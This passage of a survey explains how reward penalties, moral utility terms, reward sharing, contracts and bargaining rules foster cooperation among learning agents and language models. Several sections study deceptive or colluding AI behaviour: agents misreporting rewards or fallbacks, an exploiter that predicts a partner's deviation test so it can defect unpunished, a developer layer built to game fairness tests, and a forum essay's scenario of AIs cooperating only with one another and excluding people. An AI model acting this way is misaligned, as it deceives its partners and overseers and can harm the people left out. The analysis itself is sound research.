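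Purely selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them regularly cleared the waste. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but one envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined the agents that took too many. When the researchers delayed either penalty, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalties worked largely by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

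The best weights found were 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. The guilt weight can be far smaller than the 0.4 that the Prisoner's Dilemma requires because the running totals count each apple many times. If a total kept 95 percent of its value from one step to the next, an apple would count about twenty times, and a weight of 0.05 would act more like a weight of 1.

Both penalties had drawbacks. The envious agents in Harvest lost huge amounts of the group's reward to fines. Some of those fines served as deterrence, but the formula rewards an envious agent for lowering a richer agent's payoff whether or not anyone's behaviour improves. Hughes and colleagues call the guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when nearly the whole group had it.

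### Acting as if everyone did the same

Another way to change the reward is to ask what would happen if everyone behaved like the agent. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, write this as

*u* = (1 − *k*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *k* × π(*x*, *x*)

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against a partner who plays *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what the agent would get if the partner also played *x*. The weight *k*, between 0 and 1, is the *degree of morality*. An agent with *k* = 0 is purely selfish, and one with *k* = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule to act only on principles one could want everybody to follow.

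In the Prisoner's Dilemma the formula gives:

| | Cooperating | Defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner cooperates** | 3 | 5 − 4*k* | *k* > 1/2 |
| **Partner defects** | 3*k* | 1 | *k* > 1/3 |

When *k* is between one third and one half, the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is close to the reverse of what a designer would want. Training that raises *k* gradually would pass through this range. The thresholds apply when the agent must pick a single action. If it can randomise, it always cooperates with a cooperator only when *k* is at least two thirds, and with a defector when *k* is at least one half.

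So when *k* is above one half, the agent always cooperates with a defector. Over a thousand rounds it would earn nothing while its partner earned 5,000, although two defectors would have earned 1,000 each. With these payoffs, it has no reason to stop, because the formula scores every round the same way. Making exploitation more harmful to the agent can make it stop if *k* is below 1. If the agent loses *L* in each round it is exploited, instead of earning 0, it prefers cooperating as long as *L* is less than (3*k* − 1)/(1 − *k*). That limit is 2 when *k* = 0.6 and 17 when *k* = 0.9, and there is no limit when *k* = 1.

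The designer can avoid much of this by having the agent universalise whole strategies instead of single moves. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. If everyone played it, everyone would earn 3 per round, the same as if everyone always cooperated. But over a thousand rounds against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 999 and unconditional cooperation earns 0, so an agent with any *k* below 1 prefers tit-for-tat. How easily others can exploit a universalising agent therefore depends on what the designer counts as "acting alike", which the formula doesn't specify.

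Alger and Weibull didn't choose the formula for its moral appeal. They asked which preferences would survive if people with higher payoffs had more successors. Suppose almost everyone plays *x*, and a few newcomers play *y*. If a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ, its average payoff is

(1 − σ) × π(*y*, *x*) + σ × π(*y*, *y*)

This is the moral utility with *k* = σ. If the existing population plays the strategy that maximises it, no newcomer can do better. Alger and Weibull prove that a degree of morality equal to σ is evolutionarily stable when people can't see one another's preferences. The value of σ is one half for siblings and zero for strangers who meet at random, so selfishness is the stable preference among those strangers. Other economists have challenged the result, partly because it may fail when σ itself evolves. Still, it suggests that a high *k* suits agents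 that mostly meet copies of themselves.

The universal term is also fairly robust to the faulty instrument described earlier, which records the defector's gain as 7 instead of 5. Agents that train on the sum get true payoffs averaging 2.5, because one exploits the other. If two agents with *k* = 1 can randomise, each would defect one time in six, and their true payoffs would average about 2.8, compared with 3 for full cooperation. But somebody still has to estimate what would happen if everyone acted alike. An agent among selfish partners may never observe this, so its estimate could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

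### How strong the moral term can be

If a little concern for others helps, a designer might make that concern override everything else. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) examines when this would last. Its players play games with two actions each, add a moral bonus to some outcomes, and can see each other's moral principles. A principle is stable if the people who hold it do at least as well in material terms as any small group of newcomers. In *moral overdrive*, a stable principle stays stable however large the bonus becomes, even when it outweighs the material payoffs.

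Avataneo and colleagues prove that overdrive never occurs in a game where the moral principle makes the group better off than selfish play would. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose the agents get a bonus for cooperating with a cooperator. The bonus must be at least 2, the difference between the payoff for exploiting a cooperator (5) and the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), or they will exploit each other. It must also be no more than 2, or they will go on cooperating with partners who sometimes defect.

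A larger moral bonus lets an exploiter defect more often while the honest agents keep cooperating. With a bonus of 2.5, a partner who cooperates slightly more than two thirds of the time still gets full cooperation and earns almost 3.67 per round, while the honest agents earn 3 with one another. With a bonus of 11, the partner can defect nearly nine times in ten and earn almost 4.8.

The same reasoning applies to guilt. A guilt weight of 0.4 takes exactly 2 off the reward for exploiting a cooperator, so it is both the smallest weight that supports cooperation and the largest that leaves a partner no room to exploit the agent. With a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, the agent keeps cooperating if its partner cooperates at least about 67 percent of the time. Adding the envy weight of 5 from the DeepMind experiments helps by raising that threshold to about 98 percent.

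No designer could hit a bonus of exactly 2 when the payoffs are uncertain. The theorem also depends on players seeing each other's principles. If each player has an independent chance of failing to see the other's, no preference is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a good reason to keep the moral term in proportion to the payoffs and to make it depend on what the partner does, especially when partners have an incentive to look for ways to exploit the agent. It doesn't prove that moral rewards fail, because an engineer doesn't need stability against every conceivable newcomer.

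### Training language models on these formulas

Economists have begun to estimate the same weights in language models. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play three kinds of game. In sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In trust games, one player can invest money with another, who may keep it all. In ultimatum games, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with almost nothing.

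Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, compare the resulting estimates with those for human players:

| Weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Universal rule | about 0 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's guilt weight of 0.67 is above the 0.4 needed for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the human weight is below it. But the model's choices hardly changed when the payoffs did, and they had little connection with what it expected the other player to do. Its cooperation was probably more like a habit than a weighing of outcomes, so its guilt weight may predict little about how it would behave with higher stakes.

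Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of the model, one selfish and one following the Alger–Weibull formula. Each learned from a few hundred synthetic examples that paired a set of payoffs with the action the formula recommends and a written rationale. Afterwards, both versions' estimated weights were closer to the intended ones, and their choices fitted their expectations better. The Alger–Weibull version scored 0.84 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 0.22 for the original model, but it hallucinated just as much as the original.

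Whether the moral model learned the formula is less clear. In a simulated market with two competing sellers, the universal term is what each seller would earn if both charged the same price, which favours high prices. A seller that applied the formula to its own profit should therefore charge more than a selfish one. But the moral model charged less than the selfish model, and when the prompt encouraged competition, its price fell below the level that selfish competition would produce. This suggests that the model picked up a broader idea of decent conduct from the written rationales. A designer who chose the formula for its mathematical properties couldn't assume that the trained model has them.

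Imitating worked examples also puts little optimisation pressure on the formula. *MoralReason* (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to reward language models for following a chosen moral framework. On unfamiliar dilemmas, the score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The score for duty-based choices rose from 0.207 to 0.657 by step 75, then declined, which *MoralReason* tentatively attributes to overfitting or instability. Goodhart's law predicts such a rise and fall, but unstable training could also cause it.

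A developer could also game the tests. Chen and colleagues consider a firm that adds a layer that recognises the standard games and plays them fairly. They recommend varying the payoffs and the wording, which would expose a model that plays "fair" regardless of the payoffs.

### Sharing rewards

Guilt and universal rules change only the reward an agent is trained on, so the owner of an exploited agent still gets 0. Reward exchange moves actual payoffs between the agents. If each agent keeps a share *s* = 0.55 of its reward, as in the scheme introduced earlier, a defector who takes 5 from a cooperator keeps 2.75 and gives the cooperator 2.25.

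Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure a dilemma by its *self-interest level*, the largest fraction of their own reward that agents can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is the three fifths found earlier. A dilemma with a lower level is harder because agents have to share more of their reward.

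In games too complicated to solve on paper, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training. They first let the agents learn selfishly, so that cooperation has to overcome established bad habits. Then they lower *s* in steps, and pick the largest share at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best they observe. They applied this to three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for multiple agents:

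| Game | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Share under full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | at least 0.29, below 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Clean Up | 7 | at least 0.25, below 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | not a social dilemma | 0.20 |

Commons Harvest and Clean Up closely resemble the two DeepMind games. In Commons Harvest, the group's average total was 295 when agents kept a third of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29 percent. At 29 percent, an agent still gets two and a half times as much reward from eating an apple as from another agent eating one. In Clean Up, one agent learned to clean the river full time. It ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

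In Externality Mushrooms, cooperation was already in each agent's own interest, and sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. The payoffs look like a social dilemma because a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so agents who eat green ones eventually benefit when the others eat the new ones. A designer who had read only the rules would have added a cooperative term that wasn't needed.

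When Willis and colleagues trained new agents in the two real dilemmas, the best results came at the self-interest level rather than with full sharing. This fits the idea that some self-interest helps agents learn which rewards they caused. The estimates are rough, with five training runs per game, and depend on how well the agents learn. In Commons Harvest, seven agents never did as well as one agent playing alone, even though six could in principle have stood aside. "Full cooperation" here means the best result reached in training, which may be well short of the best possible.

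Reward exchange also relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly. Suppose both players agree to keep 0.55 of their rewards, and one defects, receives 5 but reports only 1. It hands over 0.45 and keeps 4.55, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Misreporting therefore restores the incentive to defect, even though the sharing rule hasn't changed.

### Binding contracts

Sharing a fixed proportion of all rewards is imprecise, since agents transfer rewards even when nobody has misbehaved. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents agree on reward transfers that depend on what each agent does. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, the transfers happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract, though each still chooses its own actions.

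Suppose the contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a defector to pay its partner 2.5. If only one player defects, both end up with 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating now gives 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Selfish players have good reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get 1. The table compares this with the other schemes.

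| Addition to the reward | Supports cooperating with a cooperator | Supports cooperating with a defector | What an exploited cooperator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt weight β | from 0.4 | never | 0 |
| Universal weight *k* | from 1/2 | from 1/3 | 0 |
| Share kept *s* | up to 3/5 | up to 4/5 | 5 × (1 − *s*) |
| Payment by a defector *f* | from 2 | from 1 | *f* |

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that in any game where the agents observe everything, adding contracts makes every *subgame-perfect equilibrium* jointly optimal, meaning that it produces the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent could gain by changing its policy from any point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.

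The proof concerns the agent that proposes the contract. The others will refuse any offer that leaves them worse off than they would be without a contract, so the most the proposer can get is the highest possible total reward minus what the others would get without a contract. It can get that amount by offering a contract that punishes every departure from the best joint plan and includes a payment on signing. Since the proposer keeps whatever is left over, it wants the total to be as large as possible.

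By the same argument, the player who proposes the contract can keep all the gains from cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best total is 6, and the other player would get 1 without a contract. The proposer can therefore demand a signing payment of 2. Both then cooperate, and the proposer ends up with 5 while the other player gets 1, the same as without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair, and that a designer who limits such payments may have to accept a lower total.

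The theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- The contract can use the full state of the game and every agent's actions. A simpler contract is enough if the next state always reveals who departed from the plan.
- The agents can choose from a very rich set of contracts, including any payments up to the largest total reward an agent could earn.
- Only one agent makes proposals. If two or more can, an agent may steer the game towards situations that improve its bargaining position, and the outcome can be worse for the group.

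In experiments with two, four and eight agents, the researchers used much simpler contracts, each with one adjustable number. These contracts reached the best total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In harder games, such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training worked poorly because the agents had to learn which contracts to sign before they knew how to play under them. Results improved a great deal when the agents trained first on random contracts and only then learned to propose and accept contracts. In the more complex games, this two-stage training usually did at least as well as a central controller that chose every agent's actions.

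The simple contracts were also proxies. In Harvest, an agent gave some of its reward to the others when it ate an apple with fewer than four others close by, so there was no penalty for taking one with exactly four nearby. In Cleanup, the others gave an agent some of their reward for each piece of waste it removed. That works if waste only accumulates by itself, but an agent that could produce waste would have an incentive to make more and then remove it, like the cobra breeders. The guarantee also covers only the players in the game, so two shops could use such a contract to fine whichever of them lowered its prices, even though this would hurt their customers.

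### Agreeing on a moral code

All these schemes need someone to specify the payoffs or penalties. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, the first of three informal forum essays, explores whether AI agents could instead work out acceptable behaviour among themselves. The series proposes experiments without reporting any, and its author says the approach offers no "iron-clad guarantees".

The series assumes that agents have different objectives and that each adopts a moral code, a set of rules about which actions it may take in pursuing them. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium over codes instead of strategies, meaning a code that no agent has reason to abandon. Agents judge a rule by whether it would generally help or hinder them if everyone followed it. For example, a doctor who kills a healthy patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others saves four lives on balance, but if every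 doctor could do this, people would be afraid to seek treatment. This resembles Alger and Weibull's universal term, except that the agents can negotiate over the rules and must punish those who break them.

The author suggests testing codes in simulation. Each group's code would be written in a formal language so that a program could detect violations. Agents would learn to pursue their own objectives within the rules, while the codes evolved according to how well each group did. The author expects the agents to search for loopholes and wants the experiment to expose them. In effect, the written code is a proxy for considerate behaviour, and the simulation would test it under optimisation pressure before anyone relied on it. The plan is sensible, but a code that holds up against simple simulated agents could still fail against more capable ones.

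The series also lists ways the whole approach could fail. A single dominant AI would have no group to cooperate with. Agents might become powerful enough to take what they want instead of trading for it, or self-sufficient enough not to need partners. The authority that enforces the code could be too weak to keep order, or strong enough to serve itself. Agents that cooperate only out of self-interest would stop once cooperation no longer benefited them. The author doubts that building in empathy would solve this, because agents that got rid of it might outcompete the rest. Avataneo and colleagues describe a precise version of that worry, in which exploiters prosper when the moral bonus is too large.

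The author thinks the most serious failure would be AIs cooperating only with one another, which might happen because they could communicate far faster among themselves than with people and would have different concerns. If people came to contribute little to the economy, the AIs would also have little to gain from working with them. A code that left people out could be a stable equilibrium, and it could pass the universal test, since that test is based on what is good for the group but doesn't define who belongs to it. The author thinks the group should be as large as is practical, but admits having no argument from first principles for including anyone the AIs don't need.

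## Maximising a bargaining solution

Contracts can give agents a reason to cooperate, but they don't settle how the parties should divide the gains. Under the contract scheme above, whoever makes the proposal can keep all the gains. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies rules for dividing them. Several researchers have proposed that the owners of different agents agree in advance on such a rule, written as a welfare function, which all the agents then maximise together. A single planner can also use a welfare function to set taxes, and the function can combine measures of people's power instead of their payoffs.

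### Four ways to divide ten units

Suppose two companies' agents can earn ten units of profit together, and each company's utility is the number of units it gets. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they fail to agree: *d*₁ for party 1 and *d*₂ for party 2. Four common rules for choosing the utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ are:

- **Sum of utilities:** maximise *u*₁ + *u*₂.
- **Nash product:** maximise (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).
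- **Egalitarian solution:** maximise the smaller of *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂.
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky solution:** let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the most each party could get without pushing the other below its fallback. Choose the best outcome at which (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) equals (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂), so that both get the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

If both fallbacks are zero and party 1 gets *x* units, the Nash product is *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest at 5 units each. If party 1 could get 4 units elsewhere, the product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest when party 1 gets 7 and party 2 gets 3. Party 1 gets the 4 units it could have had elsewhere, and the two split the other 6 equally.

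| Rule | Fallbacks 0 and 0 | Fallbacks 4 and 0 | Fallbacks 0 and 0, party 1's utility scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | any split | any split | 10 and 0 |
| Nash product | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 |
| Egalitarian | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 3.3 and 6.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 and 5 | 7 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

In the last column, each unit of profit counts as 2 for party 1. The sum is now largest when party 1 takes everything, so it again depends on the choice of units. The egalitarian rule equalises 2*x* and 10 − *x*, which gives party 1 a third of the profit. The Nash product doubles for every split, so the split that maximises it stays the same.

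The mathematician John Nash, who also gave his name to the Nash equilibrium, proved in 1950 that only the Nash product satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Pareto efficiency:** no other available outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- **Symmetry:** parties in interchangeable positions get the same.
- **Scale invariance:** changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility doesn't change the outcome.
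- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces the last axiom with monotonicity, which roughly means that a party must not lose when its own opportunities improve. The difference shows up if party 2 can't use more than 5 of the ten units. The Nash product still gives 5 and 5, because the limit only removes options that the parties weren't going to choose. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives party 1 about 6.7 units, because party 2's largest possible gain has fallen from 10 to 5. Like the Nash product, it is unaffected by changes of scale. (A summary table in Garrido-Merchán lists it as not scale invariant, but this contradicts the definition in the same work.)

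Bargaining can also lead to a division close to the Nash split without anyone imposing it. Suppose the parties take turns proposing a division, and each rejection shrinks the total by a factor δ. If a proposer can expect a share σ, a party that rejects an offer can expect δσ as the next proposer. The current proposer therefore has to offer δσ, which leaves σ = 1 − δσ, or σ = 1/(1 + δ). The first proposer gets two thirds when δ is 0.5 and 50.25 percent when δ is 0.99, so patient bargainers end up close to the Nash product's equal split.

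### Gaming the fallback and the reported utilities

With ten units to divide, the Nash product gives party 1

5 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

units. Each extra unit of fallback is therefore worth half a unit in the bargain. As Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out, this gives parties a reason to exaggerate their alternatives. If both overdo it, they can lose the deal altogether. Two parties who each claim a fallback of 6 leave no division of ten units that satisfies both.

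A party can also change its real fallback. Suppose either company can spend 1 unit to raise its fallback from 0 to 4, perhaps by developing a rival product that it won't need if the deal goes ahead. After subtracting this cost, the Nash product gives:

| | Party 2 doesn't invest | Party 2 invests |
|---|---|---|
| **Party 1 doesn't invest** | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **Party 1 invests** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both parties end up with 4 instead of 5. The formula also rewards threats. If party 1 can make party 2 lose four units when negotiation fails, *d*₂ falls to −4 and party 1 again gets 7.

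An agent that maximises the Nash product can also raise its score by lowering what each party would get without a deal, if the system keeps remeasuring these fallbacks. At the best split, the product equals ((10 − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2)². Lowering both fallbacks from zero to −5 therefore quadruples the agent's reward from 25 to 100, although the parties still get 5 each. Designers can prevent this by fixing the disagreement point before the agent acts, but the fixed values may go out of date.

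How a party can benefit from misreporting its utilities depends on the rule. It should exaggerate its gains under the sum but understate them under the egalitarian rule, which favours whichever party seems to gain least. Rescaling its utilities doesn't affect the outcome under the Nash product or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but misreporting the shape of its utility function can. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, party 1 values every unit equally, while party 2 is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share. The Nash product then gives party 2 a third of the total, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38 percent. Party 2 could get half under either rule by claiming to value every unit equally.

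### Owners who disagree about the facts

These rules assume that the parties agree on what each policy will lead to. Critch asks what a machine should do for two owners who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In the main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will either split a cake or give it all to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensor, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green.

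If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights won't choose it. With roughly equal weights it always splits the cake, and with very unequal ones it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

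Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy improves on for one owner without costing the other, has to adjust the weights as the machine observes the world. At each step, it maximises

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂

Here *w* is an owner's starting weight, *P* is the probability the owner's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed, and *E* is the utility the owner expects from now on. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing red makes Alice's utility count nine times as much as Bob's, so the robot gives Alice the cake. If the owners share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum.

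Surprisingly, the machine must favour the interests of whoever predicts its observations better. This rule is less appealing after the bet than before, because the total utility is 30 whatever colour the robot sees, compared with 40 from splitting the cake, and the loser has good reason to back out. The rule also gives people a new way to manipulate the machine, since anyone who can put a red light near the sensor can win the cake for Alice. Critch warns that owners may misstate their beliefs, and that Pareto optimality alone is too weak a standard, because a machine that serves only one owner can meet it. The owners still need a bargaining rule to choose the starting weights.

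### Enforcing the agreement

When each party deploys its own agent, agreeing on a welfare function isn't enough, because one agent could secretly maximise its own reward while the other maximises the welfare function. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché treat the choice of agent as a game of its own. Each owner chooses a learning algorithm, and the payoffs are the algorithms' long-run average rewards. In a *learning equilibrium*, neither owner could gain by deploying a different algorithm. The equilibrium is *welfare-optimal* if it also maximises the agreed welfare function.

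Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, aims at such an equilibrium in three steps:

1. **Learn the cooperative policies.** The agent works out what both players should do to maximise welfare, which in the experiments means the sum of their rewards. It also trains a punishment policy, whose reward is the negative of the other player's reward.
2. **Test for deviation.** The agent sees the other player's actions but not its policy. After each episode, it compares how well two explanations fit those actions. One is that the other player is learning the cooperative policy, with some random exploration. The other is that it is following an arbitrary policy. If the second fits clearly better, the agent concludes that the other player has defected.
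3. **Punish briefly.** The agent follows its punishment policy for one episode and announces that it is doing so, then goes back to cooperating. The other agent doesn't retaliate while the announcement is in force, which helps to prevent a feud.

In June 2020, Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a scheme of this kind produces a learning equilibrium if the agents can check each other's policies directly. The scheme divides time into blocks, and in each block the agents first improve their estimate of the cooperative policy and then follow it. If one agent defected in the previous block, the other learns and applies a punishment instead. The learning phases take up a shrinking share of the time, so a defector loses in the long run.

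The proof requires that punishment always leaves a defector worse off than cooperation would. It also requires an environment where the influence of the starting state fades over time, so no mistake can do permanent damage. Clifton and Riché call this last assumption unrealistic. The proof guarantees only that the equilibrium reaches a local maximum of welfare, which may be well below the best possible outcome.

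In the experiments, the agents couldn't inspect each other's policies, so they relied on the statistical test. The researchers used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. They also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

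Two learning tit-for-tat agents settled on cooperation in both games. Clifton and Riché then built an exploiter that simulated its opponent's test and defected only when it expected to go unpunished. The exploiter cooperated in the long run. An ordinary selfish learner didn't, and punishing it left the tit-for-tat agent with low payoffs as well.

Over shorter periods, the outcome depended on how much evidence the test required. These are the average payoffs over the first 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the tit-for-tat agent's payoff first:

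| Tit-for-tat agent | Against a copy of itself | Against an exploiter that expects a cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious test (punishes on strong evidence) | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |
| Sensitive test (punishes on weak evidence) | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |

The sensitive test detects the exploiter but leaves two cooperative agents with lower payoffs, probably because they sometimes punish each other by mistake. When the researchers treated these choices as a game, one owner mostly chose the cautious test, but the other occasionally chose the exploiter. Their expected payoffs were −1.23 and −1.08, still much better than the −2 from mutual defection.

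Some mistakes had a more basic cause. In the earlier Coin Game experiments, an agent could mistake a partner for a defector when the partner took a different but equally good path to a coin. Clifton and Riché avoided this by discouraging the agents from committing strongly to any one path. They report that the algorithms needed a fair amount of tuning.

The method also doesn't carry over easily from the sum to the Nash product. Standard reinforcement learning relies on the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a plan equal to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. This works for the sum of utilities, but the product of two agents' totals isn't the sum of their products at each step. If two agents take turns receiving one unit, the product of their rewards is zero at every step, but the product of their totals after two turns is 1. An agent trained on the stepwise product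 would get no reward for taking turns. Clifton and Riché conclude that welfare functions like this may need new learning methods.

Finally, the agents must know each other's rewards. Clifton and Riché call this perhaps their most restrictive assumption, since owners have an incentive to misreport those rewards. The test for deviation would not catch a misreport, because an agent whose owner lied about its utilities can still follow the resulting plan perfectly. The researchers suggest borrowing from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that give people an incentive to report honestly.

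### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents that can enforce an arrangement still have to choose one. In a repeated game between patient players, the threat of punishment can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each party more than punishment would. For example, if two agents divide ten units every day and get nothing when they quarrel, a split of 7 and 3 or even 9 and 1 can be as stable as 5 and 5. Agents can use a welfare function to choose among these equilibria, but this only solves the problem if they all use the same one.

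*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that different owners have trained separately. Its simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

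| Plan | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Toss a shared coin | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Each plan is best by one reasonable standard. If player 1's agent maximises the sum and player 2's agent maximises the lowest payoff, one always chooses Bach and the other Stravinsky, so both get nothing. Neither agent is selfish or mistaken about the game. If they also punish deviations from their own plan, each will treat the other as a defector.

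This problem arises in asymmetric games that have several defensible outcomes. Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement*, and argue that researchers have overlooked it because most test games, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, have only one obvious way to cooperate. It wouldn't arise if the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, because a shared coin toss would satisfy every welfare function that treats the players alike. Welfare functions can also rule out bad equilibria. For example, no such function would select payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

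They show that learning algorithms known for producing cooperation fail in such games, including a form of tit-for-tat that maximises a chosen welfare function and LOLA, which tries to influence how its opponent learns. They also test an asymmetric Coin Game. The agents can collect some coins only together, and these coins benefit one agent more. Either agent can collect the other coins alone. An agent that cares about equality lets its disadvantaged partner take some of the coins that can be collected alone, but an agent that maximises the sum would punish the partner for taking them.

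Their remedy is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. For instance, an agent might accept several welfare functions and look for one that its partner also accepts. If player 1's agent accepts the sum or the product, and player 2's agent accepts the product or the lowest payoff, both accept the product, so they can settle on the coin toss. In the experiments, such policies cooperated significantly more often.

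Stastny and colleagues also find a limit that adaptability can't remove, a trade-off between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation. The concert game shows why. Suppose each owner can build an agent that insists on its favourite plan or one that will accept any of the three, and that two flexible agents toss the coin:

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
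| **Player 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner does best by insisting when the other is flexible, but both get nothing if both insist. This has the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Making agents flexible about norms moves the bargaining problem from the concert to the design of the agents.

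Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) also study Chicken in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, but start with selfish agents. Many learning algorithms designed to shape their opponents' behaviour approximate a *Stackelberg strategy*, which is the best choice for a player whose opponent will see it and respond selfishly. In Chicken, this means driving straight and expecting the other player to swerve. Two such agents crash, and in the paper's version each gets −100 instead of the 1 it expected.

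Their alternative, a *Welfare Equilibrium*, keeps the assumption of a selfish response but changes what the agent maximises:

*x*\* = the strategy *x* that maximises *w*(*x*, *y*\*(*x*))

Here *y*\*(*x*) is the opponent's best selfish response to *x*, and *w* is a welfare function. If *w* is the agent's own reward, this is the Stackelberg strategy. Levi and colleagues also consider two other welfare functions, the lower of the two payoffs (which they call egalitarian) and the negative of the difference between them (fairness).

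Concern for the other player can pay in purely selfish terms. In the Tandem Game, the players get these rewards when each chooses a welfare function and then maximises it:

| | Player 2: own reward | Player 2: egalitarian or fairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: own reward** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| **Player 1: egalitarian or fairness** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Maximising one's own reward is the worse choice whatever the other player does, but which function works best depends on the game. The egalitarian function prevents the crash in Chicken, but in the standard version of Bach or Stravinsky it rates both concerts equally, so maximising it doesn't determine which one to attend. The fairness function solves that game but fails in another. Levi and colleagues know of no welfare function that works in every game. Fairness alone is also a poor objective, because a crash in which both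 drivers lose 100 is perfectly fair.

Their program, Welfare Function Search, therefore learns which function to use. In each episode, it picks one of the three, plays the game, and records its own final reward. Over many episodes, it comes to favour the functions that brought it the highest rewards. Two copies playing Chicken learned to stop maximising their own rewards and settled on a mixture of egalitarian and fairness functions, which avoided the crash. Against a naive learner, which improves its own reward without anticipating its opponent, the program learned to be greedy.

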